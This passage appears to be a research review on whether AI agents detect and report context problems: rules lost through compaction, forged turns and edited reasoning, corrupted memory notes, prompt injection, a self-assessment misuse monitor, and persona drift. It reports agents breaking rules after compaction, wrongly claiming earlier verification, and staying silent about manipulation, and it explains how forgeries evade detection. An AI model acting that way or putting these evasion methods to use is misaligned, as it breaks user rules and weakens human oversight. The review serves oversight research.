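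The models were too optimistic. On runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they usually didn't warn of failure until the last fifth. On the search task, three of the five models never correctly identified a failing run. Task performance correlated only weakly with the ability to judge progress (about 0.35), so a stronger agent isn't necessarily better at reporting trouble.

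Although these warnings came late, stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs. It also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, which lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Li and colleagues gave seven open models a tool for summarising their own context and let them decide when to use it. Some used it at unhelpful moments and others hardly used it at all. The researchers then interrupted the models at regular intervals with a short checklist of questions, such as whether a sub-task had just finished or the model was in the middle of a derivation. The models had to quote from their work so far as evidence. With the checklist, search agents' accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points higher than without any summarising, and their cost was 30% to 70% lower.

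They conclude that models can't reliably tell when their context is degrading unless something prompts them to check. The evidence is indirect because they measured tool use, not what the models said about their condition, and a model might notice a problem without using the tool. Either way, asking the model at fixed times a specific question that it had to answer with evidence worked better than waiting for it to act.

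### What compaction leaves out

*Compaction* means replacing a long context with a shorter one so that the task can continue. Usually the model writes a summary, the software deletes the old text, and the session continues from the summary. Agents typically compact when the context window is 90% to 95% full. Some do it earlier because performance has already begun to fall, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains.

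Summarizing a long context requires predicting what will matter later. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, note that exact figures and exceptions to general rules are lost first. Standing rules are at risk for a similar reason. An agent can continue its task without the instruction "don't delete anything until I confirm", but it needs that instruction to do the task properly.

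Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested almost exactly that rule. An agent had to suggest emails for deletion but not delete any until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, when the user only asked it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent broke it in 28 of those (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the rule remained.

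Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found nearly the same figure with seven other models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full history was present. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30%. It was 38% when the summary omitted the rule and 0% when the summary included it.

Chen also swapped summaries between models to find out where the failure came from. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A test of the agent alone would therefore miss the problem if a different model writes the summaries. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, but by only 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Tests that rely on obviously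 harmful requests will therefore underestimate the risk of compaction.

The loss accumulates because each summary builds on the last. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild software under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, although the instructions for writing the summary were to include constraints that should persist. Averaged over all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

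An agent may lose its instructions without any drop in its task performance. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting the conversation much more often made no meaningful difference to task scores. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' feature requests but about 36% of their instructions on how to work or what to leave alone.

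These three studies show how often rules disappear and what happens next. No agent was asked whether it had lost an instruction, so the studies don't show whether an agent would report the loss.

### Why a summary can hide its own gaps

There is a general reason to expect little from such a question. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary. Suppose that in history $H_1$ the user gave a rule, that $H_2$ is the same history without the rule, and that the compaction method $C$ drops it:

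$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2$$

After compaction, the model receives the same text in both cases. Its weights are the same as well, so the probability that it reports a lost rule must also be the same:

$$P(\text{report} \mid C(H_1)) = P(\text{report} \mid C(H_2))$$

The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate, which means an AUROC of 0.5. A more capable model would do no better, because the information is gone. Introspection can't help either, because compaction discards the earlier activations along with the text. In contrast, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model could still use its earlier activations after an injection had ended.

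The argument assumes identical summaries, and in practice a model writes a slightly different one each time. It still holds in a weaker form. Compare how often the two histories produce any given set $S$ of possible summaries. The detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate by more than the largest such difference:

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \max_{S} \big[ P(C(H_1) \in S) - P(C(H_2) \in S) \big]$$

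A model can detect a lost rule only if the rule has left traces. For example, if an agent earlier refused to email an outside lawyer and the summary includes the refusal, the agent could infer that a rule was behind it. The agent would have no evidence of a rule if the summary included only that the contract still needs sending.

A model that has information that its history was summarised can output a warning that instructions may be missing. The warning is sensible and often correct, but it isn't grounded in an actual loss, since the model would produce it just as readily if there had never been any instructions to lose. It can still be useful if it leads the agent to consult a record or the user.

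### What agents noticed after a real compaction

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, looked at a lost decision instead of a lost rule. A coding agent had to prevent stray line breaks in text copied from a terminal, and it decided to intercept the program's copying function. The first compaction came before it had written any of the code. Afterwards, it built something else and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

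The researchers saved the session just before that moment and resumed it from there many times, using different kinds of compaction. One kind used their own tool, which keeps all the visible messages word for word but removes the agent's private reasoning and tool outputs. The tool notifies the agent of what was removed and lets it query the full record.

| What replaced the history | Runs that carried out the original plan |
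|---|---|
| Nothing (no compaction) | 15 of 15 |
| The researchers' tool | 24 of 35 |
| The same tool without the notice about what it removed | 20 of 35 |
| Ordinary summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| Digest made by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |

With an ordinary summary, 31 of the 35 agents referred to the compaction, to the summary or to their earlier work as something reported to them, but none showed any awareness of having already made the decision. They identified the summary as a second-hand account but did not detect what it lacked, as the argument from identical contexts predicts.

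Twenty-six of the 35 summaries also flatly stated that the plan couldn't work, although the agent had concluded that it could. Several agents then treated this claim as their own finding, and one wrote that it had confirmed this earlier. Twelve agents checked something in the summary, but it was almost always a detail about trailing spaces that a quick test could settle. An agent's statement that it verified something before a compaction is therefore weak evidence.

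When agents were given a notice about removed material, 8 of their 37 queries to the full record were about earlier design decisions, compared with none of 37 without the notice. Six agents recovered the plan that way, and the five that did so before settling on another approach all carried it out. However, the overall difference between 24 and 20 successes could easily be chance, so the notice had a clearer effect on what agents searched for than on whether they succeeded.

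Access to a record can also create false confidence. One agent working from the digest retrieved some of its earlier searches but not the conclusions it had drawn from them. It wrote that it now had the complete context, then built the wrong thing.

This is a single case, mostly with one 27-billion-parameter model, and the researchers designed the tool that did best. They read the agents' written reasoning but did not question them, so the study measures what the agents noticed without being asked. Direct questions might produce more reports, including more false ones. The study is still the closest evidence on what agents notice after compaction.

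### Storing a list or a count of the rules

The model can tell the two histories apart if a small amount of information is kept outside the summary. Suppose the software records that the user has given three standing rules and attaches that number to every summary. If the summary lists only two, the model can see that one is missing. In a session where the user gave only two rules, the number would be two, so the two contexts would differ.

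A count of the rules shows that one is missing but not which one, so the agent still has to search the record or ask the user. The count would also still match if a summary dropped one rule and invented another. Woolford and Suzuki cite work by Chu, who found that agents' summaries sometimes introduce permissions and restrictions that nothing in the history supports. The count must come from outside the summary, because a model that rewrites its own count could make it match whatever rules are left.

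A stored list is better because it restores a lost rule rather than only showing that the rule is gone. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, save any standing rule to a list, and attach the list to the summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the rules, while the summaries alone kept 1% to 12%. The researchers tested compliance with questions that offered two options, one of which broke the rule. Models chose the compliant option about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, close to guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list.

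Chen reinserted the exact wording of each rule after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens each time. Violations returned to 0% in all seven models, and in three of them the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. This method depends on the software already having the rules. When it has to extract them from conversation, as in Wang and colleagues' system, any rule it misses is absent from both the list and the count, and the original problem returns.

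An agent can break a rule even with the rule in view. In the email experiment, the agent still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions after the user had repeated the rule. A list of rules also doesn't protect against planted text that claims to cancel one. Writing rules into the system message is simpler where an operator can do it, and many agents leave that message out of compaction. Chen saw no extra violations for rules kept there.

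No study here tested whether a count or a list improves a model's *reports* of a loss. With a list, software can check the summary against it, so the operator hardly needs the model to notice the loss.

### A test for lost instructions

An operator can test both compliance and self-report by planting rules and then lengthening or compacting the session. Five versions of the same session are enough:

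| Version | Was the rule given? | What the model reads at the end | What the version measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | The full history | Whether the model follows the rule at all |
| Long | Yes | The full history with much more ordinary work | Decline while the rule is still present |
| Compacted | Yes | A summary | Loss through compaction |
| No rule | No | A summary of the same work | How often the model complies, or reports a loss, by chance |
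| Compacted with list | Yes | A summary and the stored rules | How much the list restores |

The rules should be ones that a model has no other reason to follow, such as sending status reports only through a particular channel. They should include prohibitions and instructions on how to work, because summaries lose those most often. The compacted version should go through several rounds of compaction, using the same model and prompt that the deployed system uses for summaries.

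Each session ends with a request that invites the agent to break the rule. Compliance means little without the no-rule version. In Chen's tests, models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action only 47% of the time, so they would have seemed to follow it in more than half of the trials. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective retention:

$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{compacted}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{rule restored}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}$$

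Here $c$ is the share of sessions in which the model complies, and "rule restored" means the tester adds the rule after the summary. If models comply 50% of the time without the rule, 95% with it restored and 60% after compaction, effective retention is 10/45, or 22%, so the 60% compliance rate alone would make retention look much better than it is.

To measure self-report, the tester copies each session just before the final request and asks the copy whether it has lost any earlier instruction, and if so which. Asking a copy, as Lin and colleagues did, keeps the question from reminding the agent in the original session to be careful. The detection rate is the share of "yes" answers among compacted sessions whose summary dropped the rule, so someone has to check the summaries. The false-alarm rate is the share of "yes" answers in the no-rule version.

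If the detection rate is clearly higher than the false-alarm rate, the summaries contain some cue to the loss. The tester should identify that cue, because a change to the compaction prompt could remove it.

The long version needs a different question because the rule is still in the context window. The tester can ask the copy what rules it is working under and whether it has followed them. If the model quotes the rule correctly but breaks it when the request comes, it still has access to the rule, and a short reminder at the right moment may be enough. If it can't quote the rule, it has effectively lost it, even though the text is there. If it quotes the rule but wrongly claims to have followed it, the operator has to check its actions instead of asking.

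## Planted text, corrupted memory and manipulation by prompt

Compaction removes text that the model needs. The model's context can also contain text that shouldn't be there, such as a reply the model never gave, a step that someone inserted into its reasoning, a false note in an agent's memory, or an instruction hidden in a web page. Apart from labels for whose turn it is, little in the context shows where the words came from.

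### Checking a word against an earlier intention

In the bread experiment, Lindsey inserted a word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply. The model denied that the word was its own, but accepted it more often if he had also injected the matching concept into its activations for the earlier sentence. This suggests that the model decides by checking its activations from before the reply, which partly record what it was about to say, rather than by working out afresh from the conversation what it would have said.

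He ran the test on 50 sentence-word pairs and counted how often the model called the word an accident. For comparison, he injected the concept of another random word, to check that a disturbance alone wasn't enough. He also tried injecting the matching concept later, while the model was reading the question of whether it had meant to say the word. That didn't produce the effect, so the concept has to be in place before the word appears.

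Injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. It didn't work two thirds of the way through, where the same model best detects injected thoughts. The two abilities therefore seem to rely on different mechanisms, and a good score on one test is weak evidence of ability on the other. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many older Claude models showed it to a lesser degree.

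In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) edited the stored intention more directly in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it found the food interesting. The model tends to settle on a food before it writes anything. They started its answer with "Haggis is" and asked it whether someone had prefilled the beginning. Across five such subjects, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%.

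The researchers then replaced what the model had stored while reading the request (the keys and values that later attention steps look up) with what it stores when asked to describe haggis. The visible text stayed the same, but the probability fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth. In the reverse test, the model had chosen its own food and the researchers swapped in the haggis request. The model then disowned an answer it had written. This happened in all eight subjects they tried, though not at every timing of the swap.

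The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict. The model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to report on it, so it may never do so unless asked.

Anyone who can edit the stored intention can therefore make a forgery pass as genuine, or a genuine answer look forged. This takes access to the model's internals, which an ordinary user doesn't have. The check failed badly in Ou's haiku experiments, in which models acted as if someone had asked for a different subject. Without a warning, the models' written reasoning contained no sign of a conflict. When warned, a 7-billion-parameter model often made up a story about the user, for instance that they had corrected themselves. Ou found such stories in 8% of its reasoning after a vague warning, 33% after an instruction to reread the request, and 46% after a warning that named the true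 subject. The clearer warnings hardly increased the number of correct haikus.

### Surprise, and how a forger avoids it

A simpler check needs no stored intention. Text that a model wouldn't have written usually has a low probability under the model's own distribution. The *surprise* of a token $x_t$, given the text before it, is

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of 1 has no surprise, and the surprise grows as the probability falls. Suppose a user asks a model whether it prefers tea or coffee, and the model usually picks tea. The probabilities below are invented, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

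| Reply in the model's turn | Probability of each token | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd choose tea." (the model's own reply) | 0.6, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.38 |
| "Gotta be coffee!" (a careless forgery) | 0.001, 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 | 3.08 |
| "I'd choose coffee." (a forgery in the model's style) | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.93 |

The careless forgery has about eight times the surprise of the real reply, mostly because of its first word. The careful forgery differs from the real reply in a single token. A threshold low enough to catch it will also flag "I'd choose coffee" when the model itself wrote it, and the model completes "I'd choose" that way one time in ten (at a temperature of 1). If the forger picks something the model says half the time, the test becomes nearly useless.

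If forged text follows the same distribution as the model's own, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two. A forger can do even better by always choosing the most likely word. The forged text is then less surprising than genuine text, because random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely word.

Models do respond to surprising input. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models each read their own answers and the other models' answers. Every model was more certain about the next token when reading its own. The difference was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters, clear in those of about 70 billion, and absent in a base model. When the researchers pushed Llama's activations in the directions that represent surprising input, the model became less certain about the next token.

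This reaction doesn't seem to affect what a model reports. In the haggis experiment, the researchers split the effect of the swap into two parts, one along the surprise and uncertainty directions and one containing everything else. The first part alone did not change the model's answer about whether the text was its own, while the second reproduced the full effect. Surprise can thus change how confidently the model writes without changing that answer.

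The word-swapping benchmark, which replaced every "the" in a model's answer, supports the same conclusion. Cetoli measured the surprise of the eight tokens after each swapped word and compared it with that in an undisturbed answer. Surprise rose in all 19 models, yet fewer than 0.1% of answers mentioned that a word had been replaced. The size of the rise didn't predict how often a model remarked on the odd word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and remarked on the word in 13% of answers, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise a third as large and remarked on it more than three times as often.

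Models that did comment usually gave an innocent explanation. After "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, one apologised and claimed it had meant to write "That's all!". Another said the user had made a typing error. An operator can take such a remark as a sign that something is odd, but can't rely on the explanation.

### Planted turns and edited reasoning

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models recognize whole forged passages, using harmless preferences such as indie games over blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, then planted text arguing for the other choice. After the model had continued the text, they asked it whether all of its earlier text was its own. The tested model had itself written the main forgeries on request.

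| Where the text was planted | Claude Opus 4.5 reports it | The same, when the forger had five of the model's real answers to imitate | Sign of forgery that Opus 4.5 cited most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its reasoning | 34% | 6% | Unusual structure (97% of detections) |
| At the start of its answer | 35% | 0% | Style unlike its own (77%) |
| As a complete earlier turn | 9% | 0% | Style unlike its own (69%) |

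Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on its own text. A few samples of the model's real answers were enough to hide almost every forgery, as the coffee example suggests and the third column confirms. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate started higher and fell just as far, from 89% to 4% for planted reasoning. Rewriting the forgeries in pirate dialect raised detection to 93% for Opus 4.5 and nearly 100% for Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-coder still missed almost all of the rewritten forgeries.

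The figure for planted reasoning probably overstates Opus 4.5's ability to detect it. The researchers couldn't write into the model's hidden reasoning, so they put the forged text in its visible reply, behind a tag that marks reasoning. The model rarely writes that tag when answering a casual question, and it usually cited the tag as the giveaway. Text planted directly in the hidden reasoning would not include that clue.

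Wording mattered here too, and detection got worse for all three kinds of forgery when the question didn't mention prefill attacks and just asked whether the model had written every word. Detection got much better when the model could reason before answering, reaching 95% for planted reasoning in the most favourable setting. A warning in the system message raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, but it also made the model more likely to abandon a genuine earlier answer. That happened in 12% of the conversations that contained one, up from 1% without the warning.

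In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) used four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B), so they could edit real reasoning. They changed half of the reasoning texts and left the rest alone. Without a warning that someone might have made changes, the models did no better than chance at detecting them. With the warning, they did modestly better, though often not by a statistically significant margin, even when the researchers had deleted the entire second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's.

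The models were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models recognise abnormal reasoning in general and have no special knowledge of their own reasoning. If so, an operator could give the job to a separate model without losing accuracy. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but they located a deleted or reworded step only a few per cent of the time. The changes most likely to matter, such as a missing safety check, may well be among those that are hard to find.

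These results look worse than those for Claude, partly because the models and tasks differ. Unlike a forged preference, which contradicts what the model would consistently say, a reworded version of a correct derivation doesn't contradict anything.

### Resisting a forgery without reporting it

A model can return to its own view without reporting that anything was wrong. In 28% of trials with a forged earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but called all the text its own. In 28% of trials with a forged opening, it went along with the forgery but then reported it. Across the eight models, how well a model detected forgeries was almost uncorrelated with how often it resisted them.

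Wang and colleagues repeated the test with higher-stakes questions about ethics and about whether the model would seek power, and the gap between returning to its own position and recognizing planted text widened. When the planted text was reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its own position 87% of the time, compared with 49% for harmless preferences, but its ability to say whether the text was its own fell nearly to chance. When it objected, it called the question loaded or blamed itself for overthinking. Almost none of its replies identified the text as someone else's.

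Opus 4.5 would therefore score high on a test that counts only good final answers, and the score would not show that it almost never reported a problem.

### Saved notes and hidden instructions

Agents store notes so that a later session can continue the work, and they read web pages, emails and files written by strangers. Someone may corrupt a note or hide an instruction for the agent in a document. Researchers call the second attack *indirect prompt injection*. Neither of the checks described so far helps much against these attacks.

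A new session starts without the activations from the session in which the model wrote the note, so there is no stored intention to compare the note with. Surprise doesn't help much either, because a useful note contains what the model couldn't have guessed. In "send invoices over £5,000 to Maria", the name is unlikely whether it is right or someone has changed it. An unfamiliar style isn't a warning sign in an outside document, because someone else wrote it. The agent therefore has to rely on the content. It may notice that two notes contradict each other, or that a recipe contains an out-of-place instruction to forward emails. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that they don't know how well a model recognizes its own text when that text alternates with files and tool outputs, as it does in an agent's context.

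Research on these attacks usually measures how often the agent follows the planted instructions. A low rate doesn't show whether the agent noticed the attack. It may have ignored an instruction as irrelevant to its task, or refused it as harmful, without telling anyone. This silence matters more for memory than for a single conversation, because a false note that the agent ignores stays in memory. The agent will read it again next time and may then act on it.

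Wang and colleagues tested whether 14 models noticed when one of the assistant's turns in an ordinary conversation had been replaced with text from another source. When asked directly, several models could tell the replaced turns from the originals well above chance, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.80. When the user only asked them to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. In one conversation that showed the assistant boasting about fraud, Opus 4.5 replied that these weren't things it would say.

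These rates are for conversation turns and may differ for notes. But a note offers fewer clues than a turn because it is short, factual and often in a fixed format. It is sensible to assume that an agent will usually act on a plausible false note, or ignore it, without comment.

Asking models directly whether they wrote earlier turns works better, but their answers are hard to interpret in agent settings. When shown transcripts in which the assistant had already taken seriously harmful actions, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the turns weren't its own. The test included no genuine transcripts of this kind for comparison, so the model may just be disowning anything bad. On software-repair tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful runs as theirs than failed ones. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all runs, including most of its own successful ones.

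Some of the apparent skill came from hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had added to one model's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them substantially changed the results. Anyone who tests an agent with planted notes should therefore write them through the same software that saves real notes, because otherwise the test may measure whether the agent can spot stray tags.

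The software that stores an agent's notes can detect some corruption without relying on the model. If it records which session wrote each note and keeps a checksum (a short code computed from the text), it can detect any later change, however natural the wording. But a false note that the agent wrote because it believed a bad document will pass this check. The software also has to record each note's source so that an operator who finds the bad document can find the notes based on it.

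### Anthropic's self-assessment

A model can also review a whole conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026 to detect misuse of Claude. After each of Claude's replies, the software adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a human should look at it, and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

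On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count any harm that both overlooked. If the stronger classifier flagged 100 out of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment would flag 78 of those and about 999 others. Only about 7% of its flags would match the classifier's, which is presumably one reason for the priority score.

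These rates shouldn't be compared with those for forged text, because here Claude is judging whether the conversation is harmful, and everything it needs for that is in the text. Whether someone has distorted Claude's own judgement is a separate question, since a conversation can be harmful without such distortion, and the distortion can occur in a conversation that seems harmless. If a user asks for help with a cyberattack and Claude refuses, the assessment should flag the request, though nothing is wrong with Claude. If a corrupted note leads Claude, working as a purchasing agent, to prefer a dishonest supplier, the conversation looks like ordinary business, and Claude may correctly call it harmless while acting on false information.

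Manipulation can also spoil the assessment. In the blog post *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that the model reviewing the exchange is the same one an attacker has just persuaded. If a user has convinced Claude that a dangerous request is part of a novel, that argument is still in the context when Claude assesses the conversation. O'Shei offers no data, and the objection may be weaker than it sounds, since a direct question about safety can elicit a judgement that the model didn't apply while it was helping. The overall rates can't settle the question, because they don't separate conversations in which someone manipulated the model from those in which someone simply asked for something harmful.

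An operator could test O'Shei's claim by having a fresh copy of the model assess the same transcripts. If the copy that took part in the conversations misses more than the fresh one, and mostly where there was known manipulation, O'Shei is right. The fresh copy isn't fully independent, because it also reads the manipulative text, but it hasn't been pressed to agree for twenty turns.

If Claude answers that a conversation is harmful and that it didn't refuse, its judgement may have been impaired, because it has just helped with something it now calls harmful. The cause might be manipulation, an ordinary mistake, or a request whose purpose became clear only at the end. Even so, these are the conversations in which a human reviewer is most likely to find that someone has manipulated the model.

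## Changes of persona in conversation and after fine-tuning

A user who tries to influence a model over twenty turns may change its character as well as its opinion of one request. The model then answers questions about itself in the new character, so its self-report may shift along with the behaviour it should describe. Some of these changes last for only part of a conversation, but fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, can make them permanent.

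### Finding the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured persona from a model's activations rather than its self-reports. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. One question asked for the character's view of people who take credit for others' work, because a sarcastic character would answer differently from a diplomatic one. Another model selected the answers that clearly expressed the character. The researchers then averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over these answers to get a vector for each character.

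They also recorded each model answering the same questions as itself. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{characters}}$$

Lindsey used the same kind of subtraction to get his "bread" vector. To place a reply on the axis, the researchers average the model's activations over the reply and project the result onto $v$. A high value means the model is close to its usual self, and a low one means it is closer to some other character.

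The researchers also looked for the direction along which the characters differ most from each other, and found that it was similar to the axis, so the axis doesn't seem to be an artefact of the subtraction. Consultants and reviewers are at one end of this direction, and ghosts and bards are at the other. The three models order the characters in nearly the same way.

Steering along the axis changes what a model says about itself. When Qwen is told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally gives its own. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical when pushed further.

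### Why some conversations drift more than others

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. All three tested models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing help, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened whichever of the three other models played the user.

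A reply's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on the latest user message. The researchers turned each user message into a vector that represents its meaning and used it to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Much of the steady drift may therefore come from users whose messages escalate, rather than from the number of turns alone.

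Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models in their default persona, and coding conversations consist almost entirely of such requests. Four kinds of message moved them away from it: emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, pressure to reflect on their own workings, and demands to describe what being a model is like. One simulated user asked what the air tastes like when the tokens run out, which a poet or an oracle could answer more easily than a helpful consultant.

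Ordinary requests can also bring a model back to its normal range. In one conversation, the first message made Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. It returned to its normal range after the user asked for a few plain explanations. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns.

A model's distance from the assistant end is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the model will do harm. The researchers gave Qwen a role and asked it an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. Its position after the first reply correlated moderately with how often it complied (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen complied more often as the demon.

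### Drift in real coding sessions

Real coding sessions run much longer than 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a recorded session of 1,242 user turns and copied it at 12 points. They asked each copy a few unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was, and discarded it so that the questions couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge scored how assistant-like the answers were, from 0 to 3.

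Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Models typically said they had no preferences after the filler, but after the session they might pick Python because the feedback is instant. The gap was often there at the earliest point measured, and compaction didn't reliably remove it.

These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' because the two studies measure different things. A model that names a favourite language has become more informal, but it may still be near the assistant end of the axis. The session's content mattered little, since shuffled text or text from another session had a similar effect. The change did have practical consequences, as models in ordinary chat more often broke the format and wrote at greater length when told to reply with a single command and nothing else. One short exchange restating the assistant's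 role restored the usual tone in nearly all the models tested, although control exchanges suggest that the interruption itself caused much of the effect.

The answer to each of these questions was a self-report that depended on the text before it. An operator tracking a model's self-reports over time therefore has to compare them with self-reports given after other text of the same kind and length.

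### Keeping activations within a range

Lu and colleagues limit drift with *activation capping*, which sets a minimum for the model's position on the axis. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and a minimum of $\tau$, the rule at each capped layer is

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h_{\text{before}}, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

If the projection is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the rule adds just enough of $v$ to raise the projection to $\tau$. The researchers set $\tau$ close to the average projection for the model's usual persona. They applied the cap to every token at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

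This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to get past a model's safeguards, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests.

They also replayed individual conversations. In one, a user who believed they were awakening an AI mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With the cap, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the distress.

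Capping works whether or not the model detects any change. The projection could also serve as an alarm, since it takes little compute and doesn't depend on the model's answer. But it requires access to the activations. The evidence also comes only from simulated users and three non-frontier models without reasoning training.

### Where long conversations between models end up

When models talk to each other, no human user brings them back to practical matters, so repeated runs can settle into the same pattern of behaviour, which researchers call an *attractor*. The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping (2026) write in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that when two copies of the model talked to each other, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made of symbols, a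 pattern Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

Ko and Geiping looked for less dramatic end states. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning, and subtracted the average vector for its topic. When two copies of one model debated, their replies started out close to those of other models and gradually moved into a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. The pattern remained when they assigned no sides and when they repeated the runs.

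When different models talked to each other, each moved towards its partner's end state. GPT-4.1 nano moved on average about two thirds of the way towards its partner's region. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter of the way, and its partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. In a system of several agents, a change of persona may therefore come from another model rather than a user.

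Haiku's comments, such as "The conversation was real and constrained," aren't evidence that it has detected an end state, though they could be mistaken for such evidence. Haiku typically makes these remarks whatever the topic, so they are part of the end state. An operator who searched transcripts for them would mostly find Haiku and the models talking to it.

The researchers did ask the models for one kind of self-report, a questionnaire after each turn about their stance on the topic. Some changes showed up in the answers, such as GPT models that had started as opponents becoming more supportive. But when the two sides of Grok's debates grew alike in how they wrote, their reported stances stayed far apart. The questionnaire covered only opinions, so it didn't test whether a model could tell that its manner had changed.

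### Self-reports that stay the same while behaviour changes

A more direct test compares a model's description of its persona with what observers see. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. They chose ADHD because such a character is not typical of the training data, so any drift towards average answers should be easier to detect. Each model chatted with a neutral partner for 18 turns. At turns 6, 12 and 18, it filled in the self-report form of a standard psychological questionnaire, and three other models rated the conversation using the observer form. Both forms measure symptoms on a scale of 0 to 36.

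Between turns 6 and 18, the observers saw the character fade, and their ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom character and 2.4 for the moderate one. The models still rated themselves as fully in character, and their ratings changed by 0.2 points for the high-symptom character and not at all for the moderate one.

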